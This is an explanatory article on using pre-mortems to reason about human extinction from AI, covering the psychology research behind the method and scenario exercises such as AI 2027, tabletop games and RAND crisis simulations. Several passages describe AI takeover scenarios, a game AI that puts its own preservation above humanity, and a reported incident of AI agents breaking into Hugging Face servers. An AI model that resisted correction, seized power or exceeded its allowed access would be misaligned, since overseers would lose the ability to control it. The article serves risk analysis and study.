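# Pre-mortems for human extinction from AI: how the method works and how it weighs sudden and slow routes

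## What a pre-mortem is and what counts as extinction

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a leader asks a group to imagine that its plan has failed and explain why. The American psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams, and companies and public agencies use it to look for weaknesses in a plan before carrying it out. In a pre-mortem for human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI), participants suppose that everyone has died after the development of advanced AI systems and work back to the events and conditions that could have led to this outcome.

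Concern about this outcome is public and fairly widespread among researchers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) was written for the many people who respond to such warnings with "But how?". A good answer requires a way to find possible causes. It also requires an exact definition of extinction, because a story that ends with a ruined economy or a million survivors does not explain extinction.

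### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*, sets out the steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally consider too impolitic to mention. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep taking turns with new reasons until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

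*The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service (NWS) handout that summarises an earlier book by Klein, allows about an hour for the session and three minutes for the writing. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a disaster but not its cause. The team deals with the two or three most serious items immediately, leaves the others for a second meeting, and reviews the list every three or four months. Patty McDermott, who learned the exercise from Klein and described it for the research organisation MITRE, tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget" or "management". She adds two minutes at the end for them to write down what they could personally do to make a fiasco less likely.

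Klein's own cases illustrate what such a session can bring out. At one large company, an executive attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to interest waning when the chief executive retired. In a session on software for planners of military air campaigns, a team member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein invented the method and picked these success stories himself, so they don't test how well it works.

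The leader says that the plan has failed, never that it might fail. Part of the reason is social. Teams are usually most harmonious at the start of a project, and anyone who raises a problem then risks looking obstructive or disloyal, as McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes. McDermott saw this at a class that Klein taught in 2022. He gave the participants an agenda with some odd features and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up. Once the leader has said that the plan failed, people can voice doubts with much less risk to themselves. In a 2010 interview alongside the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Klein said that people even begin to compete to find a problem that no one else has thought of.

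The other part is how people search for causes. Someone who wonders what could go wrong still half assumes that the plan will work, and according to the NWS this narrows the search without the person noticing. Once participants treat failure as certain, they have to explain it rather than predict it, so they look for a cause that would account for the result without judging whether it is likely enough to mention. Explaining a future event as if it had already occurred is called prospective hindsight. Klein claims that it improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 per cent, though Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment behind the figure counted how many reasons people gave.

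A pre-mortem assumes failure, so the group learns nothing from it about how probable failure is. Kahneman, who likes the method, warned in the same interview that people draw confidence from a story's coherence, whether or not the story is valid. A coherent account of extinction can therefore seem more likely than it is.

In a post-mortem, people ask the same question after a real failure, when there is evidence to examine, but after extinction nobody would be left to hold one. A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is without assuming that it will happen. Backcasting usually starts from a future that planners want and works back to the steps that would lead to it, whereas a pre-mortem starts from a future they want to avoid.

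Forecasts and pre-mortems are easy to mix up. In an online discussion, *What would a pre-mortem for the long-termist project look like?*, one participant listed reasons why longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) might fail and gave them probabilities, including 10 per cent for the view being wrong. Another participant added these up, got 65 per cent, and asked whether the first had assumed failure. The first had not, so the percentages were a forecast. In a pre-mortem, which assumes failure, the 10 per cent would be a conditional probability, meaning that in a tenth of the futures where longtermism fails, it fails because it was false.

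### The outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "extinction" in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that kills billions does not count if anyone survives. A population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct either, and concluding that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and the remaining technology.

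The threshold makes a large practical difference. Critch and Tsimerman write about "omnicide", meaning events that kill all or almost all humans. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people died, eight million would still be alive. Several of the stories in their paper end with most or almost all people dead, and each would need a further step to reach extinction. But omnicide is narrower than extinction in one respect, because it covers only killing. It leaves out infertility and falling birth rates, which could also make a population disappear.

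Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but without the means ever to rebuild a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki require the loss to be permanent, so centuries of reduced capacity do not qualify if recovery remains possible, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity lastingly loses influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, though people may live on, perhaps comfortably. Existential catastrophe covers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, whatever happens to people afterwards.

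Each of the four can happen without the others. A group of people could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without a takeover because the AI did what its users wanted. A war could leave scattered farming communities that govern themselves but have permanently lost the knowledge and resources that industry depends on. That would be collapse, with survivors and no AI in charge. People could hand one decision after another to systems that work as their developers intended, until no institution could take the decisions back. They would then be permanently disempowered, even if they were numerous, healthy and rich. Finally, AI systems could seize power, keep people fed and society running, and lose power a generation later, which would be a takeover that led to none of the lasting outcomes.

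On a broad reading, extinction includes collapse and disempowerment, because the dead have no civilisation and no influence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this overlap and treat the disempowerment of survivors as the distinct case. Extinction is fully separate from the other two outcomes only if collapse and disempowerment refer to people who are still alive. Even then, the same survivors may suffer both, so the two probabilities can't simply be added. Someone who gives 2 per cent to collapse and 5 per cent to disempowerment is committed to a probability between 5 and 7 per cent that at least one of them happens.

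The definitions also determine how much an argument has to prove. People live in many places, and some depend far less than others on power grids, trade and government. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need some additional mechanism to reach all the survivors. A route is the chain of events and conditions that leads from the development of AI to extinction. Evidence that AI could cause a global disaster supports only one part of a route, and the last part, from disaster to extinction, needs separate support.

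### Speed and the number of causes

Writers on AI risk often sort catastrophes into abrupt ones with a single cause and gradual ones with many. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" risk, an abrupt large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the conventional view by quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". That phrase combines how long the process takes with how many causes and actors it involves, though the two can vary separately.

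A route is sudden if most of the deaths occur within days to a few years and result from an identifiable attack or event. It is slow if humanity's influence, means of survival or population declines over decades or longer. A route is concentrated if one or a few actors cause it, and diffuse if many actors contribute to it, none of whom need to intend the outcome. All four combinations of speed and concentration are conceivable.

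| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One group releases an engineered pathogen | The automated defences of many states escalate into a general war |
| Slow | A single AI system in control lets human numbers dwindle over generations | Firms and governments turn land and work over to machines until people can no longer feed themselves |

Automated military escalation doesn't fit the usual two-way sorting, because no government seeks the result and no single decision produces it, yet the end comes quickly once the shooting starts. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, automation makes states less dependent on trade with one another, which removes one of their reasons to keep the peace. Armies hand border defence to AI-run fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write "red lines" directly into the drones' instructions. When one side crosses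 a line, the automatic response crosses a more serious line on the other side, and the exchange spreads. Leaders find it hard to stop and look weak for trying, and the machines can keep fighting while the people behind them die.

This story is hypothetical, and Critch and Tsimerman cite no real conflict in which automated defences escalated in this way. It also ends with the death of almost all humans, rather than all. Critch and Tsimerman classify routes by intent, and they put the drone war under intentional omnicide by states because the states meant to kill somebody, even if not everybody. Intent to kill is therefore a third property of a route, and a diffuse route can still involve plenty of it.

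*What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. In the slow one, which he calls a "whimper", machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing what it can measure. In the sudden one, a "bang", systems that have come to seek influence cause breakdowns. Both involve many AI systems in wide use, so even the sudden one does not depend on a single machine. He expects the two processes to interact.

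Whether a route counts as sudden or slow also depends on when one starts counting. The drone war kills quickly after a long period of rearmament, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also ends with a trigger and a collapse that may be fast. Both could count as sudden if one measures only the period in which people die. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. People usually call this mechanism gradual, but in the story only about four years pass between the spread of language models through business correspondence and the robots' takeover of the labour force.

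### Backward reasoning under other names

Much of the relevant work on AI involves reasoning backward from extinction, or from a wider class of catastrophe, but isn't labelled a pre-mortem. Sienicki and Sienicki start from the outcomes and ask which safeguards would have had to fail, which they call a failure-mode analysis. Critch and Tsimerman start from human extinction and ask who, if anyone, meant to kill people. They call their set of answers (nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI itself) a taxonomy.

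The general techniques come from engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between methods that start from a system and branch out into the ways it could fail, and deductive methods, such as fault trees, that start from the failure and work backward. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the fishbone diagram as another backward method. The analyst draws the unwanted event as the head of a fish and the possible causes as its bones. The fishbone also appears in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review for firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks). The pre-mortem is not among the three techniques the review discusses for identifying risks, which are the fishbone, scenario analysis and risk typologies.

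These works reason backward from extinction, as Klein's method does from a project's failure, but they leave out most of his procedure. Each has only one or two authors, so it doesn't draw on private lists from a dozen colleagues with different experience, and there is no meeting where people might hesitate to speak up. Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless have a purpose close to Klein's. They write that people may privately find such scenarios plausible and still feel that it would be fantastical or aberrant to be the one who brings them up.

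## What experiments show about imagining a failure

Klein's article cites only one paper on prospective hindsight, an experimental study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington called *Back to the Future* (1989). They asked whether people explain an event differently when they look back on it rather than ahead to it. In everyday life this comparison mixes up timing and certainty, because we usually know that a past event happened but usually don't know whether a future one will.

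Mitchell and her co-authors varied timing and certainty separately, setting an event in the past or the future and presenting it as either certain or merely possible. All four combinations make sense. For example, if people at the office don't know whether a colleague resigned yesterday, the resignation is in the past but uncertain. In a pre-mortem, the failure is in the future and the leader presents it as certain.

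The event's date made little difference, but certainty had a strong effect. People who treated an event as certain gave longer explanations, with a larger share of specific incidents. A second experiment suggested that they were choosing a different type of explanation rather than just spending more time on the task. Collins puts the increase in the number of reasons at about 30 per cent. Klein's instruction therefore seems to work because it has people assume that the plan has definitely failed. Imagining the future mainly gives the leader a natural way to introduce that assumption.

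At that rate, someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would list thirteen. Mitchell and her co-authors did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the three extra ones might include the flaw that sinks the project, or they might all be far-fetched. To test Klein's stronger claim, that people get better at identifying the correct reasons, experimenters would need an event whose real causes they knew, so that they could count how many each person found.

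The imagined date of a failure may still affect which causes people think of. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* tries to reconcile earlier findings on this question that seem contradictory. Its participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and how stable the causes seemed depended on the period. In three studies reported in *Predicting Premeditation*, people judged the same behaviour more intentional when it was in the future than when it was in the past. Neither paper tested pre-mortems, but someone who pictures a future disaster may look harder for a culprit than someone who looks back on it. This matters for disasters that could happen without anyone intending them.

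### Tests of the pre-mortem

Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, each using one of five procedures. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. The comparison with the cons-only group is the most informative, because those students also looked for weaknesses. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

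Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. If a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success and its planners estimate 80 per cent, a pre-mortem that lowers their estimate to 60 per cent makes their forecast worse. Planners are often overconfident, so a reduction will often help, but a confidence rating can't show whether it did.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a smaller problem. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach. The email gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. Some students then imagined that the plan had failed completely and gave reasons. Others imagined that it had succeeded completely and explained why, and a control group did an unrelated task. Students rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and it fell more after the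 pre-mortem than in the other two groups. The effect was 0.81 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Students' ratings of how well they understood the plan followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Imagining success had no clear effect on confidence compared with the control task. Both imagination groups treated the outcome as settled, so the drop in confidence among students who imagined failure came at least partly from explaining a failure, not from certainty alone.

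In a second experiment, 43 students carried out a pre-mortem either alone or with a group. Keysor and colleagues had predicted that groups would lose more confidence but found no significant difference in confidence or understanding. With only about twenty people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that discussion adds nothing. They conclude that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation, but their results are ratings of confidence and understanding, and they leave reasons and solutions to future studies.

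Other experiments at Michigan Technological University did count reasons. In one, 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions they produced, but the kinds differed. In another, 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. Pre-mortems may help more when people don't already know the plan, but two experiments are weak evidence. In a field trial with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they used a pre-mortem than when they used a standard military procedure. They took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

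The best evidence on the quality of reasons comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which led to a 2016 article with two co-authors. In the experiment, which Collins describes in detail, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team was trained in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

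A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case in which the original planners had missed some serious risks, and the panel also checked whether the teams had found them. The pre-mortem teams did better on this measure too, which comes much closer than the 1989 experiment to testing whether people identify the right causes.

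Still, the sample was small, since 101 people in teams of at least four make at most 25 teams. Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which doesn't establish that it is superior in general. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of assuming failure. Declaring failure makes team members readier to speak up, so the gain could come from their candour, from the effect of certainty on the search for causes, or from both. An author who works backward from a disaster without a team can benefit only from the effect of certainty.

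### Explaining an event makes it seem likelier

*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) connects the pre-mortem with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once you know it happened. More than 800 scholarly papers had dealt with this bias by 2012, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). People who know an outcome struggle to recall how uncertain they were beforehand. Participants in a pre-mortem deliberately set aside their uncertainty about whether the failure will happen, but they need it again if they then have to estimate how likely the failure is.

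Explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who know it is hypothetical. Lee Ross and three colleagues showed this in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977). Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the experimenters had made up the later event, yet those who had explained it thought the patient more likely to do it.

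In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll tested whether imagining an outcome makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. In a second experiment, people imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team, and those who imagined a good season thought the team more likely to be invited to a major bowl game. Neither exercise gave people new information about the election or the team. Carroll explained the results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

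Students may have lost confidence after the pre-mortem because they noticed real weaknesses in the plan, but his results suggest that imagining its failure may simply have made failure easier to picture. The password experiment offers some evidence against this second explanation, because students who imagined success did not become clearly more confident than the control group. But that experiment was small, and students who already trusted the plan had less room to become more confident.

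The number of reasons people try to list also matters. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, some before a real exam and some just after they had learned their grades. The effect depended on both what the students thought about and how easily the thoughts came. Someone who quickly lists three ways to fail may conclude that failure is likely, while someone who struggles to find twelve may take the difficulty as a sign that it isn't. Klein asks people to write down every reason they can think of, so a long, difficult search could leave them more reassured than a short one, whatever the real risk.

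Explaining a different outcome as well can reduce the bias, if people find that outcome fairly easy to imagine. A team that wants to estimate its chances after a pre-mortem could at least spend some time imagining that the plan succeeded and explaining how.

### Causes missing from the list

People also tend to forget causes that they haven't been shown. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into the combinations of causes sufficient to produce it, and theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

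People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. The first group had assigned about 47 per cent of failures to those three branches and "all other problems" combined, so the second group should have assigned 47 per cent to "all other problems", but they assigned 14 per cent. A third group saw a version without the other three named branches and assigned 23 per cent to "all other problems", when they should have assigned 61 per cent. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches.

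These estimates are conditional probabilities, like those people assign when they rank the results of a pre-mortem. A team can list every cause it thinks of, add a line for anything else, and still give that line far too low a probability.

*Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a later test in which industry experience did not solve the problem. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo, one of the researchers behind the 1989 experiment, tested hospitality managers with a fault tree after removing six of the twelve causes listed under one branch. If the managers had been properly aware of the missing causes, they should have assigned all of those causes' probability to "all other", but they assigned very little of it there.

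Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

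If A covers two cases that can't both occur, A₁ and A₂, then naming them separately gives at least as much support as the general description: s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Dividing a category into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can therefore raise its judged probability without adding evidence. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid.

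In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole put it at 58 per cent on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 per cent when the category was split into accidents, homicide and everything else. Natural causes in fact accounted for about 92 per cent of deaths, so splitting the categories made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. A more detailed list can correct an oversight, but it can also inflate a category that people already overestimate.

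Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking an event into unusual examples could also lower people's estimates of its probability. People judged death from disease less likely when the researchers described it as death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. The effect depends on whether the examples bring typical cases to mind or distract from them. The layout of a list can therefore change the probabilities that people assign, which could matter when they compare sudden routes with slow ones.

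### Detailed stories

A pre-mortem usually produces stories in which one event leads to another. Adding an event can never make the whole story more probable, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. If each of a story's five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from those before it, the whole story has a probability of about 33 per cent.

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and studied it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked some participants for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others for the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The average estimate was higher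 for the earthquake flood (3.1 per cent) than for a flood from any cause (2.2 per cent), even though the second category includes the first. The earthquake made the flood easier to believe by giving it a cause.

Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

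Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig have argued that some supposed conjunction errors result from the wording. A person who sees "A" beside "A and B" may reasonably read "A" as "A without B", and in everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible. The first objection does little to explain the flood and Poland results, because each group saw only one version of the event. The second is harder to dismiss, but if people report plausibility when asked for a probability, they will still give a pre-mortem's most convincing story too high a number.

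Kelly and Khemlani (2023), in *Temporal explanations*, found a related kind of conjunction fallacy in reasoning about the order of events. When reports of a timeline conflicted, people preferred an explanation that reconciled the reports over the simpler conclusion that one of them was wrong.

### Generating causes and assigning probabilities

According to *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts*, a pre-mortem may help experts estimate risk more accurately and widen their thinking. The experiments give some support for the claim about wider thinking, since people who treat an outcome as certain produce more reasons for it, and the pre-mortem teams in Gallop's experiment also found better ones. But neither the confidence studies nor the torpedo experiment checked people's probabilities against how often the predicted failures occurred, and the research on imagination and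 explanation gives good reason to expect distorted estimates.

A pre-mortem and a forecast need different conditional probabilities. Participants in a pre-mortem look for causes that would probably have been present if the failure had occurred. A forecaster needs to know how often the failure follows when those causes are present, and how common they are. Going near water, for example, comes before almost every drowning but very rarely leads to one. A cause can therefore explain a failure very well and still make it only slightly more likely.

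*Planning 101*, a guide to planning techniques, recommends "Murphyjitsu", a technique much like a pre-mortem, for finding and fixing flaws in a plan. For adjusting estimates, it instead recommends reference class forecasting, in which a planner looks up how similar projects turned out. Psychologists have also tested direct ways to reduce overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* describes another technique, which prompts people to consider what information they lack before they state their confidence.

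All these experiments dealt with fairly ordinary matters, such as a password change, an election or a car that won't start. Most people have seen plans fail, and mechanics have repaired many cars. Even the torpedo scenario came from a real case, so Gallop's panel could compare each team's list with the risks the original planners had missed. There is no earlier case of human extinction to provide such a list.

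## How the exercise is carried out for advanced AI

In a literal version of Klein's exercise for AI, a group would assume that everyone has died and explain what happened. The best-known exercises on advanced AI are less direct. Their organisers ask people to write histories of the coming years or to play governments and companies in a tabletop exercise, and some writers work out one story at length. Much of this work starts in the present and moves forward, so it may never reach extinction.

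| Format | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future histories | The present day and each writer's expectations | Write, criticise one another's drafts, revise | Stories with different endings | Forward |
| Tabletop exercises | A crisis or stage of AI development that the organisers choose | Play governments, companies or AI systems | Decisions, and gaps in preparation | Forward, sometimes with a backward discussion afterwards |
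| Single extended story | The authors' view of how AI development will go | Choose each event and explain it | One detailed route | Told forward, though the authors may fix the ending first |

### Written future histories

In June 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop for writing short future histories, or vignettes. The organisers, Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo, described the procedure in their announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*. Each writer drafts a plausible history of the world with a focus on AI, and the others pick out the parts they don't believe. Sample objections included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a request to explain why and how twenty nations in a draft had promised not to build AI agents. The writer then amends the draft and the others read it again. People who didn't want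 to write could come just to criticise.

In Klein's exercise, the group records every reason before anyone assesses it. Criticism starts much earlier in a vignette workshop, which makes the stories more coherent. But participants may also reject a correct idea at the first reading because it seems strange.

The ending is also open. In a vignette one reader posted under the announcement, AI makes it easy to produce persuasive ideologies on demand. Ideologues crowd out researchers, small civil wars break out, and people lose the technology that generated the ideologies. After many stagnant years the culture is ready for science again. Its writer didn't set out to explain extinction, so it isn't a fault that the story doesn't. But a writer who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and always picks the likeliest next step would almost never write about it.

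Kokotajlo published his own history of the years 2022 to 2026 a few weeks after the workshop. He had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence and beyond but, he recalls when introducing *AI 2027*, he "chickened out". He and three colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as the continuation in 2025. It gives the team's best guess about the coming years and then splits into two branches, one ending in an AI takeover and the other in a sort of utopia. The team explains in AI Futures Project's *Our first project* that the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as "doom".

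The team invited criticism, as in the workshop, but on a larger scale. Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, anyone who finds an error can claim $100, and a high-quality alternative scenario earns $2,500. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offered several scenarios from the start, which makes readers less likely to take any one of them for a forecast. Its *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios built on two variables, one of which is whether automated AI research makes capabilities grow rapidly.

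### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a group of players replaces the single writer, and each controls one part of the world. The AI Futures Project has run its version more than 30 times. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not all.

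In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon simulation with about a dozen players. Adler played the AI, others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man played the AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Dice rolls at the start determined the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. Nobody had decided the ending in advance, and the players hoped it would be peaceful.

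Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably devise better plans than any of his. A human player may therefore understate what such an AI could do. The game can also make the AI seem more capable than it would be, because a plan only has to convince the person running the game, not work in a laboratory or a factory.

The adjudicator strongly influences the result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes software in which an adjudicator sets a difficulty and a modifier for each thing a player tries. The attempt succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. With a difficulty of 15 and a modifier of 2, a player needs to roll at least 13 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the adjudicator lowers the difficulty to 12, the chance rises to 55 per cent.

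The researchers tried this on an exercise about a real event of July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The exercise has seven roles, including the lab, the investigators, the sceptics and the next generation of AI agents. Each of its four published findings came from a single event in the game. In one, the investigators acknowledged a weakness they shared with the sceptics, which was that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted. Whether a finding like this appears may depend on one ruling and one dice roll, even if the finding is sensible.

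Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act out a race between states and AI companies. A pattern that recurs over so many games is unlikely to come from the dice, but it could come from the rules or from the facilitators, whose experience is the basis of the analysis. The AI Futures games have a similar problem. The team used more than a dozen exercises to write *AI 2027* and now starts its exercise from that scenario, so games that resemble the scenario don't independently confirm it.

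### Exercises for governments

RAND, a US research organisation, runs shorter exercises on how a government would respond to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, set 12 to 18 months in the future. Each run took two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 people. The participants, who included current and former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council.

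In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents did it. The agents are spreading around the world and taking control of factories, with no known motive. The players then review what they recommended in the first turn. In some of RAND's exercises, they also discuss what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. This discussion comes closest to a pre-mortem because the players take the disaster as given and reason back from it.

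The main finding was that the response players wanted depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China moved elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

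RAND published two more sets of results in 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, a pandemic follows, and states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

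*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the other set, held with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, as partners. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, which they had funded, ministers had to admit their own mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

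Officials in these sessions spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, so they asked for thresholds agreed in advance. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate models, because they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. The sessions are useful for learning what officials lack when they first face such a crisis, but they don't show whether having those things would have stopped it. None of the three scenarios ends in extinction.

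### A single extended story

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story that ends in human extinction. It follows an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. As in a pre-mortem, the ending is fixed, and readers know it from the book's title. But the story runs forward and shows one route to that ending rather than a list of possible causes.

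Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the dangers of this format in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website. They write that the story isn't a prediction and that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. They warn against fixating on one narrative. Each choice a writer makes may look plausible by itself, but after a fairly small number of choices the whole path is very unlikely. They still think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Where they could, they included alternatives in the story to show that these end badly too.

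The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose there are 30 routes to extinction, each has a probability of 2 per cent, and no two can happen together. Someone who bets on any particular route will almost certainly lose, but the probability of extinction is 60 per cent. With only three such routes, it would be 6 per cent. So the argument depends on how many routes there are and how likely each is to end in extinction, and a story can't establish either. The alternatives within the story don't add much evidence, since the same two people wrote them and already expected them to end badly.

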